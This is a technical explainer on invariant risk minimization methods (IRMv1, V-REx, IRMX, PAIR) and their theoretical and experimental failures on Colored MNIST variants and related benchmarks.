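Kamath and colleagues built the counterexample to IRMv1 from their two-input version of Colored MNIST. Shape $x_1$, colour $x_2$ and the label $Y$ each take the value −1 or 1. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. Shape is the better cue in both training domains, so the task looks easier than standard Colored MNIST.

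Take a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with half the squared error as the loss. Let $a$ be the average of $x_1Y$, which is 0.8 here, and $b$ the average of $x_2Y$, which varies between domains. The derivative with respect to the output scale is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2.$$

Both sides are straight lines in $b$. If they are equal in two domains, they are equal for every $b$, so adding more domains of the same kind cannot rule out any solution that survives the first two. Matching the constant terms and the terms in $b$ gives

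$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 = a\,w_1, \qquad 2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2.$$

One way to satisfy both equations is to set $w_2 = 0$, which gives the shape-only model or the zero model. The other solutions use colour:

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These solutions exist only if $a^2$ exceeds 1/2, so shape must match the label more than 85.4% of the time. The table compares the solution with a positive colour weight to ERM and the shape-only model.

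| Model | Shape weight | Colour weight | Loss, 80% domain | Loss, 75% domain | Loss, 10% domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best model with zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last model has a lower training loss than the shape-only model, so IRMv1 selects it when the penalty weight is very large. This model puts more weight on colour than the ERM model does and has a higher loss when the colours are reversed. Kamath and colleagues found that the solution moves smoothly from the ERM model to this one as λ grows, so strengthening the penalty increases reliance on colour.

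### The same failure under cross-entropy

Colored MNIST normally uses cross-entropy, which allows similar solutions. Let shape match the label with probability $q$, and let the model add a logit of $u$ towards the label that shape indicates and $v$ towards the one that colour indicates. Its logit has size $A = u + v$ when the cues agree and $B = u - v$ when they conflict. The derivative with respect to scale is again a straight line in the colour agreement. It is zero at every colour agreement if it is zero at 100% and at 0%, which requires

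$$qA\,\sigma(-A) = (1-q)B\,\sigma(B), \qquad qB\,\sigma(-B) = (1-q)A\,\sigma(A).$$

Multiplying the two equations gives $e^{A+B} = (q/(1-q))^2$, so $u = \ln(q/(1-q))$. This is exactly the weight that a calibrated shape-only model has. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{A}{\cosh(A/2)} = \frac{B}{\cosh(B/2)}.$$

The function $x/\cosh(x/2)$ rises until $x$ is about 2.40 and then falls. If colour has any influence, $A$ and $B$ differ, so they lie on opposite sides of that peak. As the influence of colour shrinks to zero, $A$, $B$ and $u$ all approach 2.40. Solutions that use colour therefore begin at $u = 2.40$, where shape is 91.7% reliable. Kamath and colleagues give a slightly higher cutoff of 92.3%.

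These cutoffs apply to models that treat the two labels symmetrically. In the standard task, shape is only 75% reliable, which is well below the cutoffs, so the task does not reveal the problem.

If shape is 95% reliable and the colour agreements are the usual 80% and 90%, the equations give $u = 2.94$ and $v = 2.04$.

| Model | Colour weight | Risk, 80% domain | Risk, 90% domain | Risk, test domain | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
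|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.73 | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.442 | 0.00040 | 0.000007 |
| Shape only | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale-test solution | 2.04 | 0.169 | 0.119 | 0.522 | 0.00063 | 0 |

All three models have a shape weight of 2.94. The last one has an average training risk of 0.144, compared with 0.199 for shape alone, so it scores better under IRMv1 at every λ. Under V-REx, the shape-only model scores better once β exceeds about 170. The equal-risk proof still applies, so a large enough β leaves colour with almost no influence.

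The scale-test solution still makes the same decisions as the shape-only model, because $B$ is positive and the prediction follows shape whenever shape and colour disagree. Its accuracy is therefore 95% in every domain, but its probabilities are wrong in the test domain. When shape and colour agree there, it gives their shared label a probability of 99%, although that label is correct only 68% of the time.

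### What trained networks do

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on real digits with squared-error loss. For each method, they trained 100 networks with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the IRM paper, and compared the spread of test losses. They did not choose the settings on test data because that would favour IRMv1.

On the standard dataset, IRMv1 had clearly lower test losses than ERM. But the IRMv1 network with the best training objective did worse at test time than a model that always predicts zero. On the version with 90% reliable shape, the two methods had similar test losses. The networks did not reproduce the theoretical result that IRMv1 should be worse than ERM.

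One reason may be that the theory assumes a model that receives shape and colour as two clean inputs. The researchers came closer to that assumption by using a network with separate branches for the gray image and the colour, and IRMv1's disadvantage became more visible. It was clearest when they also made colour the stable cue and the digit the misleading one. The failure was generally harder to see under cross-entropy.

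IRMv1's constraint is also sensitive to sampling noise in finite data. In another example, shape is 75% reliable and colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three training domains. If these rates change by half a percentage point or less, as they might through sampling noise, IRMv1's solution in the limit of a very large penalty is the zero model. A moderate λ tolerates the noise, so it is not sensible to try to satisfy the constraint exactly on real data.

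### When two predictors are both invariant

Testing the full IRM condition instead of the scale condition would remove these counterexamples, but it does not always select the safest model. Kamath and colleagues constructed domains with two inputs, where each input gives a predictor that satisfies the full condition. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where θ varies between domains from −1/6 to 1/3.

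If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects the second predictor because its training loss is lower. In new domains, that predictor's loss can rise to almost 0.5, no better than predicting zero. The probability of each label given the predictor's output never changes, but informative outputs become rarer. With a large enough β, V-REx selects the first predictor because only that predictor's loss is constant across domains. V-REx's sensitivity to the mix of inputs helps it here, although the same sensitivity harms it when some digits are noisier than others.

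### Two cues that defeat both penalties

V-REx has no such advantage if two misleading cues offset each other. Suppose each digit is coloured as before and each image also has a patch whose position usually indicates the label. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training domain and 90% in the second, while the patch matches it 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. Given the label, the cues are independent of each other and of the digit's shape, which matches the label 75% of the time, as usual.

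Both cues match the label in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of images in each domain. Both contradict it in 2%, and they disagree in the remaining 26%. The two domains are therefore equivalent for a model that gives the cues equal weight. When both cues indicate the same label, the correct logit is ln(0.72/0.02) = 3.58, so each cue gets a weight of 1.79, while the weight on shape stays at its usual 1.10.

This model's probabilities are correct in both domains for each value of its output, so it satisfies the full IRM condition as well as the scale condition. Its risk is 0.228 nats in both domains, so the V-REx penalty is also zero. The model is the ERM solution, where ordinary training ends. Since both penalties are zero there, no penalty weight can move the solution away from it.

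If both cues then match the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 14.5% and its risk rises to 2.61 nats. The shape-only model would keep 75% accuracy and a risk of 0.562 nats.

A third domain where both cues match the label 80% of the time would rule out this model, because its risk there would be 0.321 instead of 0.228. But another combination of the cues might still have equal risks in all three domains. With two independent cues, a fixed model's risk is a linear function of the two agreement rates and their product. If the risk is equal in four suitable domains, such as all the pairings of 80% and 90%, it is therefore equal at every pair of rates, and the equal-risk proof applies again. For $n$ independent cues, this argument needs $2^n$ domains.

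### How many domains does IRM need?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an exact count for a simpler class of models. The label is −1 or 1, and the features are Gaussian with averages that point in opposite directions for the two labels. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, while the other $d_e$ features have averages $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the domain. The model's input is an invertible linear mixture of all the features, and it learns a linear representation from unlimited data.

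The result depends on whether there are more training domains than changing features:

- With more than $d_e$ domains, every useful solution that satisfies the full IRM condition ignores all the changing features, apart from rare coincidences in the domains.
- With $d_e$ domains or fewer, and linearly independent averages, some solution satisfies the condition, uses changing features and has a lower risk than the best model without them.

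The second result comes from an explicit construction. One can find a direction $p$ in which the average, divided by the variance, is the same in every training domain:

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training domain } e.$$

The best coefficient on $p^\top z_e$, a combination of the changing features $z_e$, is then $2\tilde\mu$ in every domain. The combination therefore counts as stable under IRM even though each feature in it varies. For two features with equal variances and averages of (1, 2) in one domain and (2, 1) in the other, the combination is their sum, which is the Gaussian version of the swapped cues. If the variances are also equal across domains, the combined feature has the same distribution given the label in every domain, so a model that uses it has equal risks and no V-REx penalty.

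When there are too few domains, even a model that uses *only* changing features can satisfy the IRM condition. It also makes fewer errors than the best stable model in every training domain where the combined feature is strong enough. This is more likely when there are far fewer domains than changing features, as is usual with images.

Colored MNIST has one misleading feature and two training domains, so it only just meets the requirement. An image dataset with hundreds of varying background features would need hundreds of domains under this theory. However, the count is for linear models and does not predict how far a network that starts from ordinary training would drift towards a bad combination.

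For nonlinear models, the paper constructs a predictor that does not depend on the number of domains in this way. Each training domain gets a ball centred on the average of its changing features and containing almost all of its data. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only stable features, and outside them it behaves like the ERM model. The share of training data outside the balls is exponentially small in $d_e$, so the IRM penalty is too. But in a new domain far from all the balls, nearly every example falls outside them. If the misleading correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies almost every example.

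The paper extends its results to alternatives such as REx. V-REx is unlikely to detect this predictor because the predictor's training risks are almost identical to those of a good model. The theorem proves that the predictor exists but does not show that training finds it. The construction also does not carry over directly to Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit and colour in the test domain also occurs in training.

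### When the colour reveals the domain

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, altered Colored MNIST so that a network can often infer which domain an image came from. Their dataset, CMNIST+, has three colours and distributes the labels unevenly between the training domains. Each label's usual colour appears with probability ρ, and the other two colours are equally likely.

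| Domain | Images with label 1 | Usual colour for label 1 | Usual colour for label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 90% | Green | Red |
| Second training domain | 10% | Blue | Red |
| Test domain | 50% | Red, in 80% of cases | Green or blue, in 80% of cases |

A green digit probably comes from the first domain, where most labels are 1. Guo and colleagues argue that a network can satisfy IRM by representing the domain instead of the digit, because IRM's constraint is met automatically when the domains share no feature values.

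They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and chose models by loss on held-out images from the training domains. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Feature matching alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with feature matching | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
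| Grayscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

IRM remains much more accurate than ERM, but its accuracy falls to chance as ρ rises. Oversampling the rarer label in each domain did not help. The proposed remedy, feature matching, trains a second network to predict the domain from an image's features and label, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. Adding it to IRM raised accuracy by 12 to 13 points at the two lower values of ρ but did not raise it at 0.90.

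The dataset's design suggests a further reason for these failures. Redness has the same relation to the label in both training domains. At ρ = 0.90, 90% of images with label 0 are red, as are 5% of those with label 1. Shape is also stable across the domains, matching the label 75% of the time for each label. Redness is the more accurate cue, and nothing in the training domains indicates that it, rather than shape, will reverse. Feature matching can discourage a network from distinguishing green from blue, but it does not push the network to ignore redness. This probably explains why matching alone did no better than ERM.

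Shape also fails the full IRM condition here, because the proportion of each label differs between the domains. An image whose shape indicates label 1 has that label 96% of the time in the first domain and 25% in the second. The shape-only model still has zero penalty under both IRMv1 and V-REx, with a risk of 0.562 in each domain.

A model that uses only colour can also bring either penalty to zero, at a much lower risk than shape alone. At ρ = 0.90, one choice of logits for the three colours gives a risk of about 0.25 nats in every training environment, so the V-REx penalty is zero. Another choice gives zero IRMv1 penalty and an average risk of about 0.26 nats. Both objectives therefore favour colour over shape alone at any penalty weight. Guo and colleagues did not test V-REx, but by this calculation it does not solve the problem either. IRM's lead over ERM must come partly from the path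 of training, because the minimum of its objective does not favour shape.

### Applying both penalties at once

In the counterexample with one misleading cue, V-REx penalises the model that IRMv1 does not, which suggests combining the two methods. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) combine them as IRMX, which has three objectives: the average risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the risks. They prove that on the two-input version of Colored MNIST, the combined constraints allow exactly the same predictors as the full IRM condition.

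For the linear model with squared error, a model that satisfies both penalties can't use colour. A model that uses colour has zero IRMv1 penalty only if its shape weight is $1/(2a)$, and equal risks only if its shape weight is $1/a$, so it can't have both. V-REx would be enough on its own here, though, because any equal-risk model with a shape weight of $1/a$ has a higher risk than the shape-only model. Combining the penalties does not help against two swapped cues, because the ERM solution already has zero penalty under both methods.

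IRMX is also harder to tune because it has two penalty weights. Chen and colleagues point out a deeper problem with adding up weighted objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without worsening another. When the set of best trade-offs is not convex, minimising a weighted sum will miss some Pareto-optimal solutions, whatever fixed weights are used.

Their method, PAIR, replaces fixed weights with adaptive ones:

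1. Train with ERM until the network has learned useful features.
2. Give each objective a preference. The usual values are 1 for the average risk, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for the variance.
3. At each step, reweight the three gradients so that the products of preference and loss move towards equality. The large preferences push both penalties close to zero.

The table gives test accuracy in percent over ten runs on the standard dataset and on a variant based on Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, where shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

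| Method | Standard | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| PAIR | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Grayscale images | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

V-REx leads IRMv1 by only 1.3 points on the standard dataset but by 6.1 on the variant, as the counterexample would suggest. In the idealised model, excessive colour weight increased risk without reducing accuracy. But a real network has low confidence on some digits, and on those images the excess weight can determine the prediction.

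Combining IRMv1 and V-REx with fixed weights does worse than V-REx alone on both datasets. PAIR beats V-REx by 0.6 and 0.8 points, but if the ± figures are standard deviations, those leads are less than two standard errors. There is therefore only weak evidence that adding IRMv1 improves on V-REx here.

The case for combining the two penalties is stronger on tasks other than Colored MNIST. In an artificial regression problem where the label depends on only one of two inputs, IRMv1 and V-REx both used the irrelevant input, whereas PAIR almost entirely ignored it. On six real datasets from the WILDS benchmark, which covers shifts such as new hospitals and new camera locations, PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods (2.17). IRMX averaged 4.00, ERM 4.50, V-REx 7.00 and IRMv1 7.67.

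Chen and colleagues also use the penalties, together with accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, to choose between trained models. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, this raised IRMv1's accuracy on the reversed domain from 9.9% to 24.2%. That is still far below chance, so choosing a good model still required information about the test domain.

### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

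*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) applies REx's extrapolation to the IRMv1 penalty instead of the risk. It starts from a theorem that bounds the penalty in every training domain by a multiple of the total training risk. A model that reaches a low risk by using a misleading cue will therefore also have a small penalty, especially if the training domains are similar.

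REx can extrapolate because risk is an average over examples, but the IRMv1 penalty squares an average. The paper therefore squares each example's derivative first and averages afterwards:

$$J_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(f(x)\,(\sigma(f(x)) - y)\big)^2\Big].$$

One version of the method, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of these values plus γ times their variance across domains. The other, mm-IRMv1, uses their largest weighted sum, allowing negative weights, as MM-REx does for risks.

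The table gives test accuracy in percent on Colored MNIST, averaged over three random seeds.

| Network | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, 0.3 million parameters | 65.7 ± 1.6 | 65.9 ± 1.6 | 67.0 ± 1.0 |
| ResNet-18, 11.7 million parameters | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 68.1 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 0.6 |

The 3.4-point gain for v-IRMv1 on the larger network is well beyond the variation between seeds, but the differences on the small network are not. The researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain. Adding the variance version to BIRM, which replaces the fixed output scale with a distribution, raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 69.0%. During the last 50 epochs, plain IRMv1's penalty fell almost to zero on the training domains, yet its test accuracy stayed below that of the new versions.

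The new penalty has its own drawback, as it penalises even a correct model for label noise, because squaring before averaging stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. For the calibrated shape-only model on the standard dataset, $J_e$ is 0.226 in each domain, whereas the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

The experiments used a penalty weight of a million and values of γ no larger than 1. In the idealised model, those settings shrink the logits almost to zero, and the solution that minimises the objective then puts about twice as much weight on colour as on shape. The variance term is too small at that scale to change this. The networks' 68% accuracy therefore can't come from reaching that minimum, and probably reflects the features they learned during training.
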